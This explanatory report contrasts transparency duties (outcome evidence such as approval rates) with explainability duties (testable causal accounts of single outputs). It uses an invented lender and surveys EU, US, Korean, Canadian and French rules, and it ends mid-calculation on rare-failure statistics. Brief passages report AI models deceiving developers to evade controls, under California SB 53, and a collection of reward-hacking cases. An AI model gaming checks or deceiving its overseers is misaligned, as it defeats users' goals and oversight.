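# AI transparency and explainability: disclosing what a system does versus showing what caused its outputs

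## What do a transparency duty and an explainability duty each ask for?

Governments, standards bodies and companies demand transparency and explainability from artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the organisations behind them. AI systems score loan applicants, rank job candidates and write text, but outsiders often cannot tell how well a system performs or why it produced a particular result. *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (Larsson and Heintz, 2020) cites a survey of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI in which transparency was the most common principle. People still disagree about what transparency requires. An invented lender with very simple records will help illustrate the disagreement.

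Suppose the lender has records of 10,000 past applicants, 5,000 from group A and 5,000 from group B. The groups might be two ethnic groups. Each record contains a loan history, H, which is 1 if the applicant repaid earlier loans and 0 if not, and a postcode type, W, which is 1 for one sort of neighbourhood and 0 for the other. H and W are equal in every record. Model 1 uses only H and approves an applicant when it is 1. Model 2 does the same with W. On these records, both models therefore approve the same 5,000 people, 3,000 from A and 2,000 from B.

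| Group | Loan history (H) | Postcode type (W) | Applicants | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3,000 | approves | approves |
| A | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | refuses | refuses |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2,000 | approves | approves |
| B | 0 | 0 | 3,000 | refuses | refuses |

Real files are less tidy than this, but the situation does occur. In *Model Multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) call it procedural multiplicity when equally accurate models reach their predictions by different processes. They cite two credit-scoring models that make the same prediction at every data point, although the explanation for one model's decision refers to gender and the explanation for the other's refers to income and tax payments. Two such models must differ on some possible input, they point out, but nobody will observe the difference if the data contain no such input. In the lender's case,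 the missing input is an applicant with a good loan history and the wrong postcode, whom model 1 would approve and model 2 would refuse.

Which model the lender runs also matters for fairness. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* describes a common argument that formally race-blind algorithms can still discriminate through variables that correlate strongly with race, such as zip code. In the lender's records, loan history correlates with group membership exactly as strongly as postcode does, so correlation alone cannot be the objection to model 2. The objection is more that a postcode is mostly evidence about the applicant's neighbours, whereas a repaid loan is evidence about the applicant herself.

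*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) cites an old worry in statistics that looks similar, raised by Leo Breiman: if several models fit the data equally well, but each gives a different explanation of the process behind the data, how can anyone tell which explanation is correct? Breiman's question is about the world. Here, it would be whether history or neighbourhood really drives repayment, and the 10,000 records cannot settle that. The question of which factor the lender's own model uses is much narrower and has a definite answer.

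### The two duties

A transparency duty requires disclosing information that lets others assess what a system does and what results it produces. The lender would meet it mainly with outcome evidence, meaning measurements of a system's results over many cases, such as error rates, approval rates by group, test scores and incident reports. The lender would publish the same approval figures for the 10,000 past applicants whichever model it ran.

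An explainability duty is an obligation to give a causal account of a single system output, such as a score, a refusal or a passage of text, in a form that others can check and repeat. A causal account states which factors made a difference to the output and supports this by showing what happens when someone changes them. The idea comes from the philosophy of causation. According to Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, X causally explains Y if and only if changing X, while leaving other causes alone, goes along with a change in Y or in the chance of Y. If better references would have improved a candidate's chances of getting a job, with the rest of the application unchanged, then the references help to explain the rejection. The account need not describe the mechanism. In Vaassen's example, a listener can understand that a volume switch controls the loudness without understanding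 how the two are connected.

Many laws require a statement of reasons, a plain-language list of the main factors behind a decision, which may be weaker than showing what caused it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gives similar guidance in *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*. It suggests explaining an outcome by giving the main factors, the data or logic behind the result, or the reason a similar-looking case came out differently.

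A statement of reasons can be a causal account, but it isn't always one. Suppose the lender runs model 2 and writes to a refused applicant that her loan history was too poor. Her loan history was poor, which is a respectable reason for refusal, and she will probably believe the letter. But her loan history did not lead to the refusal. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) distinguishes an explanation of how a system reached a decision from a justification, which is an argument that the decision was a good one. When a self-driving car stops for a pedestrian, the stop is easy to justify as lawful and safe, but that justification leaves out how the car's software turned its input into a decision to brake. The lender's letter is at best a justification.

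### How they compare

The lender's outcome evidence describes 10,000 decisions in aggregate, while a causal account describes one refusal. The causal account doesn't show how many other people the lender refused, or whether group B received more than its share of refusals. A lender could therefore provide either one in full without providing the other.

The two duties also call for different evidence. Evidence about outcomes needs sound measurement, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the cases and the method. NIST, the US standards agency, advises in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) that accuracy figures should always come with clearly defined, realistic test sets and details of the test method, and notes that they may include separate results for different segments of the data. More measurement of the same kind will not produce a causal account. If history and postcode coincide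 in 10,000 records, they might also coincide in a million, and the extra records would not show which one affected the model's answer. The lender has to change an applicant's postcode, leave the history the same, and run the model again to see whether the answer changes.

Anyone with the decision records can check approval counts by group without access to the model. Testing a causal account requires running altered inputs through the model, which a refused applicant usually can't do. She could move house and apply again to see whether her address caused the refusal, but her income and the lender's policy might have changed in the meantime.

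Even the lender may lack information about the model. If it bought the model, it is only the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and it depends on the provider that developed it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) reads Article 13 of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, as governing transparency from provider to deployer, which does not include the applicant. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) presents a formal theory of transparency as a relation between a system and the legitimate questions of a particular role, and applies it to an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was assessing before adopting it. A candidate asks why she was rejected, a recruiter asks how the tool produced the scores, and an auditor asks whether all candidates get equal treatment. Whether each of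 them can get an answer depends on what information exists in the whole decision process and which parts of it that person can access.

A false transparency disclosure contains wrong or doctored figures, which a recount from the full records would expose. For example, the lender might report 2,500 approvals in group B when there were 2,000, or quietly omit a batch of refusals. An explanation can be false even when all the figures are correct. If the lender runs model 2 but blames loan history, it has misreported no approvals or refusals, and an auditor who checked all 10,000 files would find each refusal consistent with the letter. Brännström and colleagues warn that explanations can satisfy people without any grounding in the system's actual decision process. The lender may not even be lying, since it may have used an unreliable explanation method and believed the result.

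### Why the lender cannot just look it up

With models 1 and 2 it could, since each is a one-line rule. Most trained models are different because nobody writes the rule. A learning procedure adjusts numerical parameters until the model's outputs fit past records, and the result is a very long list of numbers. Gyevnar and colleagues contrast this with the expert systems of early AI, which represented knowledge in symbols and so offered a chain of reasoning that a person could follow. A neural network has many millions of parameters, none of which has a label such as "postcode", and a model can depend heavily on a factor that its code never mentions. Vaassen thinks it very likely that many current systems encode such information only implicitly, and adds that an implicit factor can still be a cause.

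This technical opacity is a different obstacle from secrecy, though the phrase "black box" covers both. Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022), in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, trace secrecy to owners who want to protect intellectual property or stop people from gaming the system. They use "intrinsic opacity" for systems so complex that even experts may not understand them, and "illiterate opacity" for cases where the reader lacks the technical training. A legislature can end secrecy by ordering disclosure, but it can't remove intrinsic opacity that way, because the lender's own engineers may have the same list of numbers and not know the answer either.

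Reading the source code is of limited help. Warner and Sloan (2021), in *Making Artificial Intelligence Transparent*, quote computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues, who warn that even experts often struggle to work out from code what a program will do. Larsson and Heintz note that programmers rarely intend discrimination, which tends to emerge from the combination of data and learning, where a code review is very unlikely to find it. Some models are less opaque than others, and a lender has some choice about which kind to use. Gyevnar and colleagues count a simple linear regression as interpretable, since a reasonably skilled person can see how the data lead to the prediction.

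### Unsettled usage

Official texts mostly do not separate transparency from explainability this way. The AI Act's *Recital 27*, part of the law's preamble, uses a definition from earlier ethics guidelines that makes explainability part of transparency. Under that definition, transparency means allowing "appropriate traceability and explainability", telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, and informing deployers of its capabilities and limitations. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) also describes explainability and interpretability as two critical components of transparency. The OECD covers transparency and explainability in a single principle and concedes that transparency "carries multiple meanings". NIST separates the terms by the question each can be used to answer: what happened in a system (transparency), how the system reached a decision (explainability), and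 why it did and what the decision means to the user (interpretability).

Machine-learning researchers often use "transparency" in a narrower sense. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026), which draws on a taxonomy by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, treats transparency primarily as the disclosure of a system's technical properties. One such property is decomposability, which means that every input, parameter and computation has an intuitive explanation. Gyevnar and colleagues call the mismatch between this usage and the legal one a "transparency gap". Lawyers want transparency as a means to accountability and the protection of rights, while engineers tend to treat it as a feature of an algorithm that is worth having for its own sake.

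Vaassen goes further than any of the official texts by defining transparency itself in causal terms. A system is transparent to a person to the extent that she is in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. By that definition, a lender that published all its approval figures and nothing else would do very little for transparency.

Warner and Sloan instead separate the two terms. They call a system explainable if someone can give a human-understandable explanation of any particular prediction. They call it transparent for a regulatory purpose if the regulators can explain its predictions well enough to serve that purpose. They argue that explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient for this regulatory transparency, so a system can have both, either one alone, or neither. The separation is useful, but their regulators still need to know why the system makes its predictions,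 and approval counts alone would not satisfy them. Chen (2024) probably comes closest to the division between the two duties. In *AI Governance Roundtable #2*, a report on a discussion in Singapore, Chen assigns general openness about a system to transparency and the reasoning behind its outcomes to explainability. Chen also uses a refused loan as the example. But Chen's explanations are lists of contributing factors, and Chen does not require anyone to test them.

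Some of this disagreement is only about labels, but the labels matter once a rule requires "transparency" and the lender has to decide what to send. On one reading a table of approvals would do, and on another the lender must give every refused applicant a tested cause. Brännström and colleagues report considerable confusion about what AI systems must provide, and to whom. From here on, this report therefore uses the two words in the senses given above, whatever a statute or a paper calls its own requirement. An article headed "transparency" imposes an explainability duty if it demands a causal account, while a "right to explanation" that a list of factors can satisfy imposes no such duty. Fixed definitions let readers ask of any provision what the discloser must produce and who could catch a false answer. They also differ somewhat from ordinary legal usage, where "explanation" often means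 no more than a statement of reasons.

### What falls outside the distinction

Three common kinds of disclosure provide neither outcome evidence nor causal accounts. One is disclosure of training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) discusses requirements for this in California's generative AI law, Assembly Bill 2013, and in the EU's AI Act. It highlights the argument that disclosure rules can be easy to adopt without giving consumers protection they can act on. Even if the lender published all 10,000 records with names removed, readers still could not tell model 1 from model 2.

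The OECD does not generally extend transparency to source code, and Chen considers full disclosure of it neither feasible, because of trade secrets, nor meaningful to users. Training code alone also doesn't show how a particular trained model works, because one training program can produce models that work differently. Black and colleagues list the random numbers that set a model's starting parameters among the sources of this multiplicity. An auditor who also obtained the learned parameters could run the model and test it, and the tests would supply evidence of what caused its outputs.

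The last is notice that an organisation is using AI at all, which the OECD puts first among the meanings of transparency. An applicant who learns that a model scored her knows to ask about it, but she does not yet know how often the model is wrong or whether her postcode contributed to the refusal.

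## What do current laws require to be disclosed or explained?

Laws on decisions about individuals, such as refusals of credit, mostly require a statement of reasons. Laws on hiring tools and on the most powerful AI models mostly require evidence about outcomes. A few provisions come close to requiring explainability, because the reasons given must be the ones the system really used. However, these provisions usually give the recipient no way to check the reasons.

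### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies when a computer alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. That person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Only recital 71, in the preamble, explicitly mentions a right to an explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) recounts that scholars disagreed over whether the binding articles contain a full right to an explanation or only a limited right to information.

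In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, largely settled that disagreement. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. (The Court had already ruled in 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, that an outside agency's score can count as an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it.) The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic to CK. The agency claimed a trade secret and challenged the order in court, but lost in 2019. It had told her only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it had disclosed to her also showed very good credit standing, which seems inconsistent with refusing her the contract.

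The city of Vienna then declined to enforce the 2019 decision because it thought the agency had already done enough. CK challenged this, and the administrative court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what the agency still had to tell her. The expert listed the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores the agency had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the other information. With this information, she could have recalculated her own score and seen whether the agency applied the same rule to other people.

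The Court of Justice set a lower requirement, under which CK could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the specific result. The explanation had to let her understand which of her personal data the system used. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty, since an ordinary person could not follow either. A company cannot refuse to explain a result because the process is complex. If it claims the information is a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person receives.

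Because of the word "actually" in this test, the invented lender breaks the rule if it runs model 2, which looks only at postcode type, and blames the applicant's loan history, however sensible the letter sounds. The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The lender might write, "With the other postcode type, we would have approved you." This causal statement is true of model 2 and false of model 1, and the lender can test it.

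But the CJEU did not give the person who receives the explanation a way to check it. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must allow CK to determine if the decision really rested on it, and warned that otherwise any company could supply incorrect information. The CJEU answered that she can verify her personal data under another part of Article 15, and that Dun & Bradstreet must explain why the real result differed from the one it gave her. It did not adopt the expert's list of other people's scores. A data protection authority could test the explanation, because Article 58 of the GDPR lets authorities obtain all the information they need for their work, but the applicant has to rely on the authority choosing to do so.

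Some earlier national rulings required even less. Górski cites an Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court, which both held that companies need only disclose the weights of factors across all cases. These weights can mislead an individual. In Górski's example, income might carry half the weight in a model overall, although credit history decided that person's case. After the 2025 judgment, a company that disclosed only overall weights would probably struggle to defend itself, since the Court referred to the result for the particular person.

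### The AI Act

The AI Act applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems, including those used in areas listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must include accuracy figures and, when appropriate, performance for specific groups of people, both of which are outcome evidence. They must also describe, "where applicable", what the system can do to provide information relevant to explaining its output, so a provider whose system lacks this capability has little to describe. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available, and to override it. Neither article gives rejected applicants any direct rights.

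Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of a system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. If the person asks, the deployer must explain clearly and meaningfully the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Unlike the GDPR's right, this one also covers decisions in which a human takes part.

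The explanation required by Article 86 of the EU AI Act is closer to a statement of reasons than to an account of causes. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), a paper on tracing causes in systems made of several interacting AI components, accepts that the article does not require anyone to identify which component made the difference. It says the right "terminates at exactly the layer at which causal attribution would have to begin". Article 12 requires automatic logs for spotting risks and monitoring the system in use, but it lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. A deployer could therefore keep every log the Act requires and still lack the records needed to rerun one applicant's case.

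### Did Article 86 move to December 2027?

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changes the timetable in Article 113 so that Sections 1, 2 (which contains Articles 13 and 14) and 3 of Chapter III apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. The earlier date was 2 August 2026, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from FPF, a privacy think tank.

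Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, because the new timetable does not defer Chapter IX, which contains it, and the list of amendments includes none between Articles 77 and 95. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* reaches the same conclusion.

Article 86's start date did not change, but it is much less clear whether anyone can use the article yet. One difficulty is that Article 6(2), which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is in a deferred section. A company could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the systems in Annex III.

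A clause about older systems limits Article 86 more firmly. Under Article 111(2), as the European Union amended it in 2026, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before "the date of application of Chapter III" only if those systems undergo significant design changes from that date on. For Annex III systems, the natural reading of that date is 2 December 2027. On that reading, every Annex III system in use today is exempt for now from everything except the Act's outright prohibitions, so Article 86 applies to almost nothing. A lender that never significantly changed its model could stay exempt after 2027 as well, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A court might resist a reading that leaves a right formally in force but binds nobody to honor it. Still, a refused applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone before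 December 2027.

### Consumer credit in the EU

Article 86 may not matter much for loans. It applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right, and Górski concludes that Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) applies instead for credit scoring. EU countries had to apply their national versions of the directive from 20 November 2026. Consumers can now obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of how the lender assessed their creditworthiness, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. The right applies even if the processing was only part of the assessment, so the lender cannot avoid this duty by having an employee sign off the refusal.

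Górski finds the content of this right "anything but clear". The "logic" might mean just the fact that an AI system took part, a list of the data it used, each factor's usual effect, each factor's effect in the individual case, or the full set of formulas. The directive's wording resembles the GDPR's, which Górski treats as a guide to interpreting the directive, so the "actually applied" test probably extends to the directive too.

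A true explanation would matter to the applicant because the directive also restricts what a lender may consider. Article 18(3) requires an assessment to use relevant and accurate information on income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. A model that uses only postcode type is hard to reconcile with that requirement. The applicant can raise this objection only if she learns that her postcode determined the decision, and a letter about her loan history would hide that from her.

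### Credit notices in the United States

SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, observes that borrowers, regulators and courts have traditionally insisted that lenders explain why they refuse credit, and that merely pointing to an algorithm conflicts with this practice. The US practice is about fifty years old. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must generally notify the applicant within 30 days and either give the specific principal reasons or say that the applicant can request them. Stating only that the applicant did not reach the qualifying score is not specific enough.

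The official commentary on Regulation B requires the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if its connection to creditworthiness would be unclear to the applicant. The commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car. So the lender running model 2 would have to name the postcode, and its letter about loan history would be unlawful. But the notice can be very short, because the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

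For scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and reports the factors on which she fell furthest short. The other compares her with the average of all applicants. The two can disagree. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income and 5 for loan history:

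| Factor | Her points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 18 | 8 | 14 | 4 |
| Loan history | 5 | 12 | 7 | 13 | 8 |

The first method puts income at the top of the list and the second puts loan history there. Both lists are lawful.

A traditional scorecard only adds up points, so each shortfall from the average shows how much that factor lowered the total. If an applicant's income points rose from 10 to 18 and everything else stayed the same, her total would rise by exactly 8. Anyone with the scorecard and the averages can repeat the calculation. US law therefore gets quite close to a replicable causal account for this type of model, even though the applicant sees only the names of the factors. In a neural network, the effect of one factor can depend on the values of all the others, and there may be no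 separate points to compare. The commentary allows any other method that produces substantially similar results, but it gives no test of similarity for such a model.

A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers scores from credit bureaus. A lender that relies on such a score to refuse someone credit must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, in order of their effect. This is plainly a requirement to disclose causes, but the Act gives the consumer no access to the scoring model, so she can't confirm the order.

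### Disparate impact and hiring audits

Individual notices don't show how a lender treats groups. Under US disparate-impact rules, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group and the company cannot justify it. The rules don't generally require companies to publish figures, but they have given companies that fear a claim a reason to measure their results by group.

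Federal policy has turned against this approach. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, proposed removing disparate-impact liability from it. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. Agencies cannot repeal disparate-impact liability in employment, because Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. The November proposal left the credit notices alone, so federal credit policy has been weakening its rules on outcomes without changing its requirement to give reasons.

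New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, relies directly on evidence about outcomes. An employer or employment agency may use an automated tool to substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions only if an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year and the employer or agency has published a summary of the results. The auditor calculates the share of people the tool selects in each category of sex, race or ethnicity, and the combination of the two. The auditor then divides each share by the highest one to get an "impact ratio". For tools that produce scores, the auditor instead uses the share of people who score above the median.

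If the lender used model 2 to screen job candidates, with the same numbers as in its loan records, it would select 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The impact ratio for group B would be 40 divided by 60, or about 0.67. Model 1 would produce the same ratio. The law sets no minimum ratio, but it requires the employer to tell candidates at least ten business days in advance which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. This is a general list, so a rejected candidate learns nothing from it about her own result.

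### Frontier AI laws

Laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, deal with dangers to the public. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law defines this risk by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. When these developers release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

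SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The report must give the date, why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short plain description, and whether internal use of the model was involved, so a developer can file a complete report without knowing what caused the model's behavior.

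The main federal proposals rely on evaluations, so a regulator could block a model because of what it did in a test, without an account of why it did it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals from members of Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing a model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

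### South Korea and Canada

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers "high-impact" AI, which includes loan screening. Affected people can claim a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind the system's final result. Operators must also prepare a plan for explaining results, the main criteria and an overview of the training data. Both duties apply only as far as technically feasible. The EU court did not accept complexity as an excuse for a company not to explain, but the Korean text seems to leave room for that excuse, which would most benefit operators of the models that are hardest to explain.

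Canada's Guideline E-23, issued by the federal banking supervisor, takes effect in May 2027. It is only slightly relevant to the distinction between disclosing what a system does and showing what caused its outputs. It sets out how banks and insurers should manage the risks of their models, including AI models, through testing, documentation and monitoring. Explainability is one factor they must consider, in proportion to the risk. The supervisor can ask to see the results, but the guideline gives no rights to borrowers who are refused loans.

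### Lawyers' explanations and engineers' explanations

Even where a law clearly requires an explanation, engineers' methods may not produce one that meets the requirement. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derived requirements from several areas of European law, including data protection, product safety and liability, and the duty of company managers to check that advice is plausible. Each area called for explanations with different properties, and existing methods did not fully satisfy any of them. The methods were particularly weak on correctness, also called faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computed. An explanation needs this property to meet a legal test based on what a company "actually applied".

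Lawyers may look for other qualities in an explanation before faithfulness. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) showed legal scholars the output of several explanation methods, then surveyed and interviewed them. The researchers could not conclude that any one method complied with the GDPR. Some scholars may not have fully understood the methods' technical properties, and their judgments depended closely on whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights. Focusing on rights is a reasonable way to read the GDPR, but it could let a clear and useful explanation pass even if it were false.

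Górski argues that technical explanations are the wrong thing to give consumers. In earlier studies, people who saw the output of popular explanation methods were unsure what to make of it. Lawyers, who are used to facts and chains of argument, got passages of text with the most influential words highlighted. Górski compares the lender to a judge, who is expected to give reasons based on the facts and the law, not to disclose which neurons fired during deliberation. A judge who relies on an expert witness can't just say that the expert decided, and a bank should not be able to say just that the credit score decided. On this view, the consumer needs a justification that she can understand and argue with.

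Górski is right that a list of weights is of little use to most applicants. But even an excellent justification can have nothing to do with the decision, like the lender's letter about loan history. Górski wants both a justification and a technical explanation, which would help if someone compared them. He also proposes having a language model write the justifications from the case data and the output of explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to guard against invented facts. The resulting text would be only as accurate about the model as that output, and probably much more persuasive than it.

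*An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) argues, more pessimistically, that legal explanations presuppose that a decision has intelligible causes and a normative justification, and that most machine-learning systems can meaningfully provide neither. The claim about causes seems too strong, because the lender can still test whether the postcode mattered, however opaque the model is. The claim about justification is harder to dispute, because no such test can show that a postcode is an acceptable reason for refusing a loan. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026), which matches explanation methods to the Act's provisions, likewise assumes that a legal explanation may have to go beyond causes. A law could sensibly require both a cause and a justification, but a lender should not be able to satisfy it by giving a justification instead of the cause.

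### Does any law require a replicable causal account?

French law comes closest to requiring an explanation of what caused a particular output, but it covers only public bodies. Since 2017, when a French authority uses an algorithm to make a decision about someone, that person can ask how and to what extent the algorithm contributed, which data it processed, and which operations it carried out. The authority must also disclose the parameters and any weights as applied to that person's situation. The information must be intelligible and must not reveal legally protected secrets. In 2018, France's Constitutional Council added that an authority must control its algorithm well enough to explain in detail how the algorithm was applied to the person. The Council also ruled that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control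 and approval.

If the lender were a French public fund running model 2, the applicant would receive the rule and her own postcode type. She could then calculate the result herself and check whether a different postcode type would change it. If the fund used a neural network, the same duty would require it to give her millions of parameters, which would not be intelligible. The fund would then have to use a simpler model or fail to comply with the law.

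Apart from this French rule, none of these provisions requires a company or authority to give an affected person a causal account that she could repeat. Several do require it to name the real causes. Under the GDPR and Regulation B, giving a false reason is illegal, even if it is plausible, but detecting the breach depends on a regulator or court having access to the model and testing it.

| Provision | Who receives the information | What they receive | Kind of evidence | Status in December 2026 |
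|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Art. 15(1)(h) | Affected person | Procedure and principles actually applied to her data | Statement of reasons that must be true; a causal statement can satisfy it | In force |
| AI Act Arts. 13 and 14 | Deployer and its staff | Performance figures and help with interpreting outputs | Mainly outcome evidence | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| AI Act Art. 86 | Affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Statement of reasons | Applies since 2 August 2026, but perhaps to almost no systems yet |
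| Consumer Credit Directive Art. 18(8) | Loan applicant | Logic, risks and effects of the automated assessment | Statement of reasons | National rules due to apply since 20 November 2026 |
| US credit notices | Loan applicant | Principal reasons, or key factors behind a score | Statement of reasons that must be true; close to causal for additive scorecards | In force |
| NYC Local Law 144 | Public and job candidates | Selection rates and impact ratios by group | Outcome evidence | In force |
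| California SB 53 | Public and state government | Risk framework, assessment results, incident reports | Mainly outcome evidence | In force |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Federal regulator | Evaluations of models | Outcome evidence | Proposals |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Affected person | Main criteria and principles, where technically feasible | Statement of reasons | In force |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Bank or insurer and its supervisor | Model tests, documentation and monitoring | Mainly outcome evidence | From May 2027 |
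| French rules on public algorithms | Affected person | Data, parameters, weights and operations in her case | Causal account, replicable if the model is simple | In force |

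## What can evidence about outcomes establish?

Outcome evidence can show how often a system refuses people, makes mistakes or misbehaves, and whether some groups fare worse than others. But the figures depend heavily on how people measure outcomes, and a figure that is accurate for one set of cases may be badly wrong for another.

### Producing the figures

Measuring outcomes requires choosing a population of cases, a result to count and a comparison. For the invented lender, the population is the 10,000 past applicants, the result is approval, and the comparison is between groups A and B. The lender could, for example, have looked only at last year's applicants or counted repaid loans instead of approvals.

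Yoo (2024), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, argues that companies should disclose evidence about outcomes both from tests before release and from use afterwards. Tests before release help show how robust a system is, and whether it meets its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend. Evaluation has to continue after release because some problems appear only when a system faces hostile users or interacts with other systems.

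Incident reports are one kind of evidence from use. *Your AIs don't do what you want* compiles over 3,000 examples of reward hacking, in which an AI system passes the check on a task while defeating the task's purpose. The worst cost thousands of dollars. The collection proves that this happens in ordinary use, but it can't give a rate, because nobody counted the tasks that went well. Three thousand failures would be far more alarming in 10,000 tasks than in a billion.

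The form of publication also matters. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected 116 bias audits of hiring tools published under New York City's Local Law 144. In some, the selection rate for a group did not equal the number of people selected divided by the number who had applied. The researchers could catch this only because the same table gave the counts. Some employers and auditors also posted new audits at the web addresses of the old ones, which erased the earlier figures.

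### What the lender's ratio shows

The lender's approval rates of 60% for group A and 40% for group B give an impact ratio of 0.40/0.60 = 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline that US employment regulators issued in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact (also called disparate impact). The rule is a rough guide and doesn't determine whether anyone broke the law. It was written for employment, but it is still a useful yardstick for lending. To reach 0.8, the lender would have to approve 400 more people from group B, which would raise that group's approval rate to 48%.

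A low ratio can be due to chance if the groups are small. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) follows US guidance in counting a disparity as adverse impact only if it is statistically significant as well as large. The lender's gap easily passes that test. If every applicant had the same 50% chance of approval, the approval rates of two groups of 5,000 would typically differ by about one percentage point, and the lender's rates differ by 20. If a lender approved six of ten applicants in one group and four of ten in the other, the ratio would also be 0.67, but the gap could easily be due to chance.

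The ratio measures a real disparity, and calculating it requires only the decisions and the group labels. But models 1 and 2 have the same ratio, so it cannot show whether the lender could defend the disparity by pointing to unpaid loans or only to postcodes. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, makes the same distinction. It reports impact ratios, but for evidence about a model's decision logic it uses pairs of applications that differ only in the name.

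### Failures too rare to see

Approvals and refusals are common, so a few thousand records are enough to estimate their rates well. Safety tests often look for failures that should almost never happen, so finding none is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Suppose a developer runs n independent trials and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

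(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

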